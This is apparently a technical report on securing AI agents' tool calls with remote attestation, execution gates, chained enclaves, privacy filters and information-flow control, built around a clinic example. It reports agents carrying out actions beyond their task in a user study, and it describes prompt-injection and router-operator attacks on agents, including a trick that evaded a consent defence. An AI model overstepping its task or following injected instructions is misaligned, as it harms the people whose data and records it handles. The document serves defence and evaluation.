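1. The host writes down the limits: this server, this tool, this patient, adding but not deleting, and no forwarding to services outside an approved list.
2. A verifier checks evidence from the record store's software and signs a result with a time and an expiry date.
3. A lease issuer combines that result with the OAuth token and the limits. If the clinic's policy conflicts with the records company's, it refuses.
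4. The host sends the call with the lease and proves that it holds the key named in it, so a thief cannot use a copied lease.
5. An *execution gate* in front of the tool checks the token, lease, key, software identity, age of the evidence and limits. Only then does the tool run.

The records company or its hosting platform controls the gate. Ding and colleagues assume that the gate is honest and that no call can bypass it. In an attested service, the gate naturally belongs inside the record store's enclave. Its code is then part of the measurement, and the clinic can confirm that every route to the tool passes through it.

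### What the ACLE-MCP tests show

Ding and colleagues compared five modes on four kinds of ordinary task and six kinds of misuse, repeating each ten times. The latency figure is the p95, the time within which 95% of permitted ordinary requests finished.

| Mode | What it checks | Misuse blocked | p95 latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | Access token | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Attestation on connecting | Token, and server software once | 0% | 17.30 ms |
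| Stateful policy | Tool, parameters and order of calls | 83.3% | 11.06 ms |
| Capability only | A short-lived permission without a software check | 66.7% | 11.57 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | All the conditions above | 100% | 15.34 ms |

Every mode completed all the ordinary tasks. The comparison is partly unfair to attestation on connecting, which scored zero, because the misuse included calling the wrong tool, calling tools in the wrong order and reusing a permission for a later step. Attestation on connecting was not meant to enforce such limits. The stateful policy used no attestation and still blocked five of the six kinds of misuse, so the table mostly shows the value of limits on calls.

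In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues removed one part of ACLE-MCP at a time and ran 190 attacks against each version. The complete design blocked them all. Without the freshness check, 20 attacks succeeded, all of which exploited old evidence or a change made after the check. Without attestation and the link between lease and software, 30 succeeded, including those that substituted other software.

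They also varied the *freshness window*, the maximum age of evidence that the gate accepts. With a window of 50 milliseconds, the gate blocked every late swap of the server's software. It blocked 60% with a window of 500 milliseconds and none with 5,000. Shorter windows will block more late swaps elsewhere too, but the percentages depend on how long the researchers waited between the check and the call.

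Very short windows are also hard to use over long distances. Evidence sent between continents can easily be more than 50 milliseconds old when it arrives, and the gate will then refuse the call. The verifier and lease issuer would therefore have to be close to the tool server.

The main tests used simulated attestation, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. An optional version checked signed evidence from a software imitation of a security chip, but did not tie every claim about the server to that evidence. The latency figures are also provisional. Attestation on connecting was the slowest mode even though it made fewer checks than the full design, which suggests that differences of a few milliseconds reflect the test set-up. The full design's 95th-percentile latency comes from only 40 requests, so the slowest two or three determine it. Ding and colleagues describe the results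 as evidence of feasibility, not readiness for production.

Frequent checks detect replaced software and withdrawn versions, but not an attacker who takes over the record store through a bug, because the launch measurement stays the same. Limits on each call still help, as long as the attacker has not also taken over the gate.

### How often to check

Ding and colleagues match the check to the risk of the call. A low-risk call needs only ordinary access, a medium-risk call can reuse a recent check, and a high-risk call needs fresher evidence and may need a single-use permission. If the host is unsure of the risk, it can raise the call's risk class but never lower it.

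A clinic needs to classify reads carefully, because even a search can disclose patient details in its arguments. The host should therefore assess what the wrong software could learn or change through each call, and require a more recent check when the possible harm is greater.

| Call in the clinic | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a public guideline, with no patient data | A wrong answer | Approved server and tool, with attestation on connecting |
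| Read one patient's record | Disclosure of that patient's details | The same, repeated at a fixed interval and whenever the vendor withdraws a reference value |
| Add a note or change a prescription | Wrong treatment | A new report for this call, and a single-use permission for this patient and operation |
| Delete records or send them to another organisation | Permanent loss, or disclosure of many records | The same, with the doctor's approval of the exact details and a signed receipt |

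The stricter checks are fast enough for occasional calls. With post-handshake attestation, a new report adds a network round trip and, based on timings by Weinhold and colleagues, only a few milliseconds more. A model usually takes far longer than that to write the call.

cMCP, the open-source policy gateway, signs its evidence once per session by default, and Siddique explains that operators have to configure it to sign a receipt for each call. A receipt arrives after the tool has run, so it can help the clinic investigate a deletion but cannot prevent one. If the server cannot supply a new report for a call that needs one, the host should refuse the call and tell the doctor why.

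## Chains of attested services

When a doctor adds a note to a patient's record, the assistant sends the note to the record store, which later copies it to a backup service. The assistant never connects to the backup service. If that service can read the copy, the clinic needs evidence about software that neither its own app nor the assistant has checked.

### How one check can cover several services

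In *chained attestation*, each service verifies the next one before sending it data. The clinic's app checks only the assistant, but that check can cover the other two services because each service's measured code contains its rule for accepting the next one.

1. The app compares the assistant's measurement with a reference value. A reviewer has read the code behind that value and found a rule that limits patient data to record stores with certain measurements.
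2. The assistant applies this rule when it connects to the record store. If the vendor removed the rule, the assistant's measurement would change and the app's check would fail.
3. The reviewer has also read the record store's code and found a similar rule for the backup service. The record store applies that rule before it sends a backup.

The app makes one check, but someone still has to review three programs.

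The app could instead verify all three services itself. This gives it direct evidence about each enclave but does not show where the data goes. The app might check a genuine backup enclave while the record store sends its copies to a different machine, so the reviewer still has to read the record store's forwarding rule.

In a third arrangement, a shared manifest lists the reference values for all the services in the group. A coordinator checks every service against the manifest, and the services communicate only with others that have passed.

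| | App verifies every service | Chained attestation | Shared manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the backup service | The app | The record store | The coordinator |
| What the app needs | A reference value for each service | A reference value for the assistant | A reference value for the coordinator, and the manifest |
| What a reviewer reads | Every service's code | Every service's code, especially its acceptance rule | The coordinator's code, the manifest and the services it lists |
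| Main weakness | The app may be unable to reach the inner services | One lenient rule weakens everything behind it | Whoever can change the manifest can admit new software |

### Tinfoil's router

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a chain of two enclaves. The client library verifies a router, and the router verifies the enclave that runs the requested model. A file compiled into the router ties each model name to a GitHub repository. To point a name at a different repository, Tinfoil has to release a new router with a new measurement.

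Tinfoil's ordinary backend gives the router only the host names of possible model enclaves. The router checks each enclave much as the client library checks the router. It takes the expected measurement from the latest signed release in the model's repository, requires that release to appear in Sigstore's public log, and rejects any enclave whose attestation report does not match. It forwards each request only over a TLS connection that uses the key in the enclave's report.

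The router repeats these checks periodically and whenever an enclave's key changes.

The measurement of Tinfoil's router fixes the repository for each model name, and the latest release in that repository determines the weights. Tinfoil can therefore update a model without releasing a new router, but anyone who can publish a release there can also change the weights behind a name without changing the router. The change would leave an entry in the public log, but a user would have to look for it. Tinfoil maintains that the router cannot silently substitute another model because the attestation includes the mapping from model names to weights, but the mechanism supports a slightly weaker conclusion.

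The router also makes such changes easier to find by publishing, from inside its enclave, a list of every model it serves, with the repository, release, expected measurement and keys of each admitted enclave. It separately lists enclaves that failed the checks. A user who has verified the router can fetch this list over the same connection and treat it as evidence. Each response names the model enclave that produced it, so an auditor can save the lists and compare them with the responses.

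Users often cannot check the model enclaves directly, because those enclaves restrict incoming connections. They can still check the published releases offline.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple expanded the system's security guide on 7 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), part of a service that tracks changes to companies' documents. Three of the topics that ConductAtlas recorded in the new version concern chains:

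- **Transitive Trust.** PCC nodes validate the attestations of other nodes on behalf of the user's device.
- **PCC Agent.** This software runs on proxy nodes and coordinates tool calls across PCC nodes, following a workflow specific to each application.
- **Multi-Turn Agent.** This handles conversations and tool use over a persistent connection and limits the state it carries from one request to the next.

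A proxy node therefore sits in much the same place as Tinfoil's router, but it also coordinates the tools. Some of those tools, such as speech synthesis and embedding generation, run inside PCC, so calls to them stay within the trust boundary. For some data held outside PCC, Apple uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that fetches a record without revealing to the server which record it is.

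The first check takes place on the device. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs and identified the background program that sends requests and validates a node's attestation. They also found that outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's published binaries from source. In one test, Private Cloud Compute nodes accepted an access token with an invalid signature, although the published source code includes a signature check. An attacker would still have needed a separate valid token to make a request.

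Dittmar and colleagues did not test the checks between nodes, but their result means that a reviewer who finds an acceptance rule in published source code should confirm that the running service applies it. Apple provides a research environment where outsiders can run the same software that its servers run.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including tool use by agents. The new nodes use Intel's TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several measures that address attacks on attested connections:

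- An append-only ledger lists all the Google hardware in the system. A diversion attack with a key from some other machine would fail if clients check reports against this list.
- For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A key stolen from one vendor's chip would then not be enough to forge the evidence.
- A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and takes no outside input, which makes them harder to steal through a bug in the model software.

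Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source host system so that outsiders could inspect that layer too.

Apple approves all PCC software, wherever it runs, and its devices reject anything else. This makes the chain easier to manage than the clinic's, where the vendor and the records company release software independently. It also means a user who doubts Apple's approval cannot rely on a second company's judgement further along the chain.

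### Contrast's manifest

Contrast, from Edgeless Systems, protects applications that run on Kubernetes, a common system for managing groups of containers across many machines. Each group, called a pod, gets its own confidential virtual machine. A further enclave runs the Coordinator, which enforces the manifest. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, the process works as follows:

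1. The operator uploads a manifest with the expected measurements, the hashes of permitted policies, and hashes of the keys that may authorise later changes.
2. Each pod starts with a policy that fixes which container images it may run, by hash, and which environment variables and storage it may use. The pod's attestation report contains a hash of the document that holds this policy.
3. The Coordinator compares the report with the manifest. If they match, it gives the pod a certificate.
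4. The pods use these certificates to connect to each other over mutual TLS.
5. The user verifies the Coordinator and reads the manifest.

The user gets one statement about the whole application, however many pods it has. But the operator uploads the manifest after the Coordinator has started, so the Coordinator's measurement alone does not show which services it accepts. The user also depends on Contrast's command-line program, because it contains the reference values for the Coordinator. Edgeless Systems therefore tells users to verify that program first. (Contrast's TLS connections also had the relay weakness described earlier.)

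The operator could show a user a good manifest and replace it an hour later. Edgeless Systems' *Service mesh* describes a defence in which the Coordinator replaces the *mesh CA*, the certificate authority that signs the pods' certificates, whenever the manifest changes. A user who trusts only the mesh CA they obtained during their own verification will refuse the connection after any change, and can then inspect the new manifest. A user who trusts the longer-lived root certificate accepts all future manifests in advance.

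The Coordinator keeps past manifests in a history linked by hashes, so nobody can alter an old one unnoticed. But Edgeless Systems' *The Contrast Coordinator* documents a command that deletes the history, so an auditor should keep copies. The auditor should also check each pod's network settings, because mutual TLS is optional for each pod and an operator can exempt individual ports.

### An attested router in front of an ordinary provider

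Many AI agents reach models through an LLM API router, a service that offers several companies' models at one address and handles accounts and billing. The router decrypts every request, so its operator can read and change traffic in both directions. Xie and colleagues tested four attacks by a dishonest operator: rewriting a tool call on its way back to the agent, swapping a software package for a lookalike, making such changes only when a chosen keyword or tool appears, and searching the traffic for passwords and keys.

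Their system, AEGIS, puts only the code that carries the messages into an enclave. Login, account selection and billing stay on the ordinary host. The host chooses a route by name, and the enclave looks up the address in a table, Δ, in its measured image:

destination = Δ[route name]

The enclave rejects any name that is not in the table. The tested table had three valid routes, so a dishonest operator could choose among those approved destinations but not add another. A small program on the user's machine verifies the enclave before releasing the request.

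All four attacks worked against an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code took 3.7 milliseconds on an ordinary host, so the enclave and related checks accounted for the other 2.0 milliseconds. Opening a session took a further 12 milliseconds. The delay per request grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1 MB message and 183 milliseconds for 4 MB, still short compared with a model call of about a second. The researchers measured these delays with a local stand-in for the provider. In separate runs with three real providers, all 300 requests succeeded.

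The relay has only 851 lines of code, which makes it practical to review. To test this, the researchers planted ten flaws, and OpenAI's Codex found eight while Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten. But the agents reviewed a minimal copy of the code, and a malicious author would probably hide a backdoor more carefully than the researchers hid these flaws.

The chain in AEGIS ends at the model provider, which receives readable requests on ordinary servers. The enclave checks the provider's certificate but gets no evidence about the code the provider runs. Xie and colleagues leave attestation of the next service to future work. With it, the router would require an approved measurement from that service and could carry only ciphertext.

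### Publishing attestation through domain names

To verify another service, a service needs to find that service's evidence and know which software to accept. Most programs have no code for this. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, propose using DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses.

In attested DNS, a domain's owner publishes a policy for the software that may run under the domain name, and the service supplies attestation records to show that it complies. The name servers check these records and store them in an append-only log, according to CircleID's *New Paper Proposes Attested DNS to Secure Domain Names With Trusted Hardware*. The name servers also run in enclaves, so clients can verify the software that checked the records. The researchers demonstrated the system with services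 on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, and wrote a browser extension that checks the attestation.

Ordinary browsers can still connect because the system works with public certificate authorities, but they don't check the attestation. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues argue that these browsers still benefit as long as some other clients do check, because those clients can deter an attacker or identify who was responsible. This is weaker protection than refusing a bad connection, since an attacker may have read a patient's record before anyone finds the evidence in the log.

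The record store could identify its backup service by domain name and get the evidence from the name servers. It would then accept whatever the domain's owner permits, including later versions that the clinic has not reviewed.

### A hop that accepts too many versions

A rule that accepts several measurements makes the user depend on all of them. If A(m) is the set of measurements that a service with measurement m accepts for the next hop, the user has to trust:

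T(m) = {m} ∪ all the measurements in T(n), for every n in A(m)

Suppose the assistant accepts two versions of the record store, and each of these accepts three versions of the backup service. The clinic then depends on up to nine programs, including the assistant. An operator can choose to run any accepted version, so one old version with a known flaw is enough for an attack.

A rule that accepts any software signed by a certain company also accepts whatever that company signs later. Tinfoil's router is stricter and accepts only the latest release from each model's repository. This works only if the router can learn which release is the latest. Tinfoil's caching proxies cannot forge release data, but they can withhold it, so a client that relied on one could remain on an outdated release. Tinfoil's Go verifier and command-line program let users pin the expected release, but this feature is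 still in beta.

### Updates to the last service

The strictest rule accepts one exact measurement. For the assistant (m₁), the record store (m₂) and the backup service (m₃), this gives:

m₁ = H(code₁, m₂)

m₂ = H(code₂, m₃)

H is a hash function. A one-line fix to the backup service changes m₃ and therefore m₂ and m₁. The records company has to release a new record store, the vendor has to release a new assistant, and the clinic's app needs a new reference value. To avoid an interruption, each service also has to accept both the old and new versions of the next service in the chain for a while.

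Two services cannot verify each other by exact measurement alone. If the record store's code contains the backup service's measurement, the backup service's code cannot contain the record store's, because computing each hash would require the other first. At least one service must instead check the other against a signing key, a repository name or a manifest.

These looser references also make updates easier. In the design by Jing, Steiner and colleagues (2025), all running copies of a service share one identity, and services verify their dependencies recursively by these identities. Contrast keeps the measurements in the manifest, so updating one pod leaves the code of the others unchanged. But the update also replaces the mesh CA, so the operator has to roll out all the services again to give them new certificates.

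### Cached checks

Services save time by reusing recent checks, but the ages of those checks can add up. Suppose the assistant and the record store each keep a result for ten minutes. The record store verifies the backup service at 9:00. Just before 9:10, it reports to the assistant that every service behind it has passed. The assistant relies on that report until just before 9:20, when the evidence about the backup service is almost twenty minutes old, even though both services have kept to their ten-minute limits.

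For a result that passes through several caches, the limits c₁, c₂ and so on add up:

maximum age = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If the records company withdraws a flawed version of the backup service at 9:01, the assistant could keep treating the whole chain as sound and sending notes until 9:20. The record store checks again at 9:10 and can stop the backups then. To avoid the longer delay, the record store should pass on the time of the original check, and the assistant should calculate the expiry from that.

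Some systems keep verification results much longer. According to Tinfoil, its local proxy, which lets ordinary applications use the service, verifies the router and then relies on the router's key for the rest of the session. Contrast's pod certificates are valid for a year, though a new manifest or the end of the pod usually cuts this short. A client that relies on a remembered key will not notice if someone has since withdrawn the reference value.

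### The first unattested hop

The guarantee ends at the first unattested service that can read the data. An attested service later in the chain cannot restore it, because the unattested service's operator may already have kept a copy. Tinfoil's web search, for example, runs in an enclave but sends its queries to an ordinary search company.

Data can pass safely through an unattested machine if the sender encrypts it for the attested service that will receive it. Tinfoil uses this method when a customer's own server has to handle logins or billing. The client encrypts the message body with a key from the enclave's attestation report. The customer's server can read the headers and forward the message, but it cannot decrypt the body.

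### The clinic's backup service

The safest backup service for the clinic is one that never receives readable records. If the record store encrypts each backup with a key that stays in its enclave, the clinic does not need to verify the backup service's code to keep the records confidential. The backup operator still learns the size and timing of each backup.

The clinic has to ask who can recover the key if the enclave fails. The Coordinator in Contrast derives a pod's secrets from a *seed*, which a person called the seed share owner can recover after a restart. The other input, according to Edgeless Systems, is an identifier in the manifest, which is not secret. If the records company is the seed share owner and encrypts the backups with one of these secrets, it can derive that secret outside the enclave and read the backups. To prevent this, the clinic would have to hold the recovery key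 itself.

The record store also has to detect outdated copies of its data, as with any data an enclave saves. Tinfoil warns that its encrypted storage volumes do not detect outdated copies. The record store should keep the hash and number of the latest backup somewhere the backup operator cannot change them, and check any backup against them before restoring it.

Some backup services need readable data, for instance to find and restore a single patient's record. The record store then has to verify the service, and the clinic's reviewer should look for the following:

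- The record store's measured configuration lists exact measurements for the backup service, normally one, with a second only during an update.
- The record store repeats the check before each backup and reports the original time to the assistant. Backups are infrequent enough for this to cost little.
- If the check fails, the record store saves the doctor's note, holds back the backup and alerts the records company. Refusing the note would harm patient care without protecting the record.
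- The record store publishes the list of backup enclaves it has accepted from inside its own enclave, as Tinfoil's router does for models.
- The same conditions apply to any service that the backup service contacts.

If the backup service sends readable copies to an ordinary storage company, the record store drops to the inventory's class for unattested providers. A limit on the call, like ACLE-MCP's ban on forwarding outside an approved list, could prevent those copies if the record store enforces it for backups too.

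## Using tools that cannot be attested

The clinic's web search runs on another company's ordinary servers, so no attestation report covers the code that reads the query. The same is true of most useful outside services. The assistant can still limit what the provider learns and check the results before acting on them.

### How Tinfoil's web search works

Tinfoil has published the design, source code and test results of a web search for its attested service. According to Tinfoil's *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026), a search runs as follows:

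1. The user's app encrypts the conversation and sends it to an enclave.
2. A model in the enclave writes a search query based on the conversation.
3. A filter, also in an enclave, looks for personal data in the query.
4. The enclave opens a TLS connection directly to Exa, a search company, and sends the query with an API key that all Tinfoil users share.
5. Exa returns its results, and the model uses them to write an answer.

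The hardware enforces only part of the privacy in these steps.

| Protection | What enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil cannot read the query | The enclave, which encrypts the query for Exa | The size and timing of the traffic |
| Exa does not receive the user's account or IP address | Measured code, which sends every query under the shared key | Clues in the wording or timing of a query |
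| Exa stores no queries and passes none to other companies | A contract | Whether Exa's software complies |
| The query contains no personal identifiers | A classifier | Identifiers that it misses or that its rules allow |

The contract commits Exa to "zero data retention". This gives Exa a legal reason to delete queries, and a later court order cannot recover a query that Exa never stored. The contract does not stop an intruder from copying queries as they arrive, which is apparently how thieves took prompts carrying a zero-retention flag in the Dragos test. Tinfoil's November 2026 FAQ describes such agreements as contractual protection, distinct from enclave isolation at the provider.

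The FAQ also lists recipients that someone reviewing only the search enclave would miss. In Tinfoil's chat app, a second company may receive the addresses of pages the model tries to open. Maps load directly on the user's device, so Apple receives the map location and the device's IP address. Tinfoil's terms forbid health information protected by the US law HIPAA without a written agreement, so a clinic also has to check its contract with Tinfoil.

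### What a shared key hides

With Tinfoil's design, the search company, Exa, sees one enclave address and one API key for all users. If a user's own device ran the search, Exa would see that device's IP address and probably an API key belonging to one person. The November FAQ nevertheless warns that Tinfoil's design does not guarantee anonymity, because a query's contents can identify someone. For example, a search that mentions a rare disease and a small town may be enough to identify a person.

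Timing can also identify a user. Tinfoil sees when each user's encrypted message arrives, and Exa sees when each query arrives. Suppose a service receives one message every ten seconds on average, and each search leaves the enclave within two seconds of the message that caused it. About four times in five, no other message arrives within those two seconds, so anyone with both sets of records can match the user to the query. At 50 messages a second, about a hundred messages would arrive in that time, although repeated searches by one user would narrow down the candidates.

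Tinfoil's post acknowledges that its user base was small enough for this attack to work, and that a court could compel both companies to take part. Adding another relay would hide nothing more from someone who already had both sets of times.

The clinic's vendor should use one key for all its customers. If it gives each clinic a separate key to simplify billing, the search company can group the queries by clinic.

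### Filtering personal data from queries

The January post describes a filter that blocked any query in which it found personal data. Tinfoil still documented a blocking filter in August, but by November its web search guide described one that removes the sensitive parts of a query and sends the rest.

The current filter removes personal email addresses and phone numbers, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It removes a private address or date only if the query also identifies a private person, and it leaves the person's name. If a doctor's assistant searched for a patient's name, date of birth and "sertraline low sodium", the filter should remove the date, but Exa would still receive the name, the medicine and the symptom.

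The filter is also optional for developers who use Tinfoil's programming interface, who must request it each time. Those who call the search server directly get default settings that they can override, according to Tinfoil's guide to the server. If the check fails, the server does not send the query. The filter does not examine the addresses of pages the model fetches, so a patient's name in an address goes out unchanged.

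Tinfoil tested the earlier filter on 8,976 user turns from customer-support conversations. The model wrote a search query for 1,955 of them, and the filter flagged 55 queries for personal data. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, found personal data in 53 queries. By this count, the filter caught 51 of them and missed two, and its other four flags were false alarms.

In a separate test, the filter found 95% of the personal data in 1,000 samples that all contained some. The expected number of misses is:

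misses = number of queries × share with personal data × share of those that the filter misses

| Set of queries | Share with personal data | Share of those missed | Misses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 53 of 1,955, or 2.7% | 2 of 53, or 3.8% | About 102 |
| Samples chosen for personal data | 100% | 5% | 5,000 |

The results differ by a factor of about 50 mainly because personal data was rare in the first set and present in every sample of the second. With the second set's miss rate, the customer-support queries would produce about 136 misses per 100,000, close to the 102 observed. The two tests therefore agree fairly well about the filter. (With only two observed misses, the true figure for customer support could be anywhere from about 12 to 370.)

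A clinic should estimate its own share of queries with personal data. If one query in five contained an identifier, a 5% miss rate would give 1,000 misses per 100,000 queries. That total would include only what Tinfoil's rules treat as personal data. For example, the query "sertraline low sodium age 71" would pass without being counted as a miss.

Private information retrieval can fetch a record from a fixed database without disclosing the query. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute and to fetch ready-made images that match common phrases, but Apple Intelligence still searches the web for current information. The basic technique requires the server to process every record for each query, since skipping a record would reveal that the user did not want it. Researchers including Alexandra Henzinger, whose work MIT CSAIL has profiled, are trying to extend such methods to whole search engines.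 The clinic could more realistically use private retrieval for a medicines database.

### Information-flow control

*Information-flow control* tracks where data came from, whereas a filter checks the words in a query. The host labels every piece of data, combines the labels when the model derives new data, and checks the resulting label before each tool call.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe a confidentiality label as the set of parties allowed to read the data. If the model derives text z from x and y, only parties allowed to read both may read z:

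readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A call that sends data d to recipients R passes the check only if:

R ⊆ readers(d)

Suppose the clinic and the record store may read a patient's record, and anyone may read a treatment guideline. If the model writes a query after reading both, only the clinic and the record store may read that query. The host therefore refuses to send it to the search company, whether hostile text or an ordinary mistake led the model to write it.

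A second label records whether data is trusted. Web pages and outside letters are untrusted, as is anything derived from them. The host can then refuse a consequential action, such as changing a prescription, if untrusted text could have influenced the decision.

Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either the recipients are allowed to read it or the model decided to make the call in a trusted context. This stops prompt injection, but it is too lenient for the clinic, because a model that had read no hostile text could still put a patient's name into a web search. The clinic needs to check the recipients every time a tool sends data out.

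These checks run in the host, so the assistant's measurement covers them.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 introduced most of the ideas that later work builds on. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any outside content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the program's language as a restricted form of Python. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values from untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks the origin and permitted readers of each value and checks them at every tool call.

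Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It stores untrusted results in variables that the main model cannot read without opening them. The model can pass an unopened variable to another tool or use a separate model to answer a question about it. Opening a variable makes the whole conversation untrusted and restricts later tool calls. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

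FIDES can also limit an answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and relax the label because so little information can pass through. The clinic could use this for searches by having measured code build each query from one entry in a list of 2,000 medicines and one in a list of 500 laboratory findings, with no free text. That allows a million different queries, so each carries at most about 20 bits. Such a query is too small to hold the text of a letter. Hostile text could still cause a query to identify one of 10,000 patients, which takes 13 or 14 bits, but only a recipient who knew the encoding could read the message.

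### Security and lost usefulness

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares published systems and lists CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo as 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that CaMeL and a newer system resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks, even with their policies switched off. In those tasks, keeping untrusted text away from the planning model was enough to stop the attacks.

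CaMeL does worse on harder tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, for instance because a checkout page tells the customer to log in first. CaMeL let no attack succeed, but it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. A doctor's question often needs a second search based on the results of the first, so the clinic's work looks more like AgentDyn's tasks than AgentDojo's.

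Labels also tend to become stricter as work continues, because combining labels can remove readers but never add them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this *label creep* in groups of agents. Sensitive labels spread less when agents could send data directly to each other and when a few dedicated agents held all the sensitive tools, but even the best arrangement did not prevent the spread. The clinic could give the record store to a separate agent, but it would still need a rule for releasing some information, such as the fixed-format query.

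Several designs from 2026 recover part of the lost usefulness:

- Kolluri and colleagues told the model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, their agent completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action managed 24.3%.
- Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, have the agent read untrusted text in a temporary branch of the conversation, which returns only an answer in a fixed form. No attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded trials, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks.
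- Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, put the checks between the model and its tools. Leaks fell to between 0 and 3.3% of private items, and agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

Shim and colleagues also show why a model's own judgement about privacy is not enough. They tested a defence that told the model to obtain consent whenever someone requested information. An attacker avoided it by sharing a document and asking the agent to fill in its section. The model treated this as collaboration and never started the consent procedure. This and two similar tricks extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, while the attacks that the defence's designers had considered extracted at most 3%. In the new system, a model still decides whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, but it does not see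 the conversation, so the attacker has less chance to influence it.

Most of these results come from attacks that researchers fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues note that twelve earlier defences also looked strong in such tests, but attackers who knew how the defences worked then broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They also tried an attack designed against Progent, which restricts tool calls with fixed rules. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attacks. This is encouraging, but they used one small model and one attack template.

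Wrong labels would defeat the checks even without a clever attack. For example, if a doctor pastes a stranger's email into the chat, most systems will treat the email as the doctor's own trusted words.

### Asking the user

The assistant could show the doctor each query and wait for approval. Tinfoil decided against this because one question can trigger several searches and users would tire of approving them.

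The evidence on approval fatigue supports that decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, though the company was promoting that check. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that would not easily explain the decline within a session.

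Letting users write the rules does not remove the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents carried out 148 actions beyond their task under policies that participants had written. Participants had approved 133 of those actions when the agent asked. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests.

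Approval is more useful when requests are rare. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user who receives an email with ten tasks can approve the email once as a trusted source or approve ten separate actions. In the clinic, the host could send fixed-format queries without asking and show the doctor the exact text of any other query that contains information from a record. The doctor would then see few enough requests to read them.

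### Checking what comes back

TLS prevents strangers on the network from altering search results, but the search company can still return any results it chooses. The clinic has four partial checks on those results.

**Signed responses.** A provider can sign each response with its own key. The signature must cover the query, the time and the result, or someone could reuse an old answer. Unlike TLS, a signature can still be checked after the connection closes and after the response has passed through other machines. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation from a known source might justify less restrictive labels. But a provider can still sign a false or hostile answer. Similarly, Alibaba's valid certificate did not make the text it sent to AI agents safe.

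**Proofs of TLS origin.** A user cannot prove to a third party what a server sent over an ordinary TLS connection, because both ends hold the same encryption keys and the user could have forged the reply. TLSNotary, an open protocol, solves this by splitting the user's copy of the keys between the user and a second party, the notary. The user must commit to the encrypted reply before learning the full key, and can later reveal selected parts of the reply. The website needs no changes.

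An attested assistant can offer similar evidence more simply, because its measured code checks the server's certificate and receives the reply inside the enclave. It can then sign the reply with its attested key, and an auditor who trusts the enclave can accept the signature as evidence of the reply's source. Either method proves which server sent the data, but the data may be wrong, and the server still reads the query. With TLSNotary, the auditor must also trust that the notary did not collude with the user.

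The assistant can cross-check a tool's answer by asking a second provider and comparing the results. This works better for questions with one correct answer, such as a maximum dose, than for open searches, where honest providers return different pages. Tinfoil notes that most search services rely on Google's or Bing's index, so two brands may repeat the same error. Even independent indexes can contain the same false page. Cross-checking also sends the query to a second company, so it is a poor choice for anything sensitive.

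The host can label every tool result untrusted, keep it away from the model that plans tool calls, and refuse consequential actions based on it. These measures limit what hostile instructions in a result can do, but they don't make its content true. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that hostile text can still cause a false answer to be chosen from the permitted ones. A page that gives the wrong dose can harm a patient even if it contains no hidden instructions, so the doctor still needs to see the source.

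Marking untrusted text for the model is a much weaker defense. In the tests by Li and colleagues, special markers around tool results reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8% to 27.6%, but slightly increased it for Llama 3.3.

### Do reputable search results make prompt injection a minor risk?

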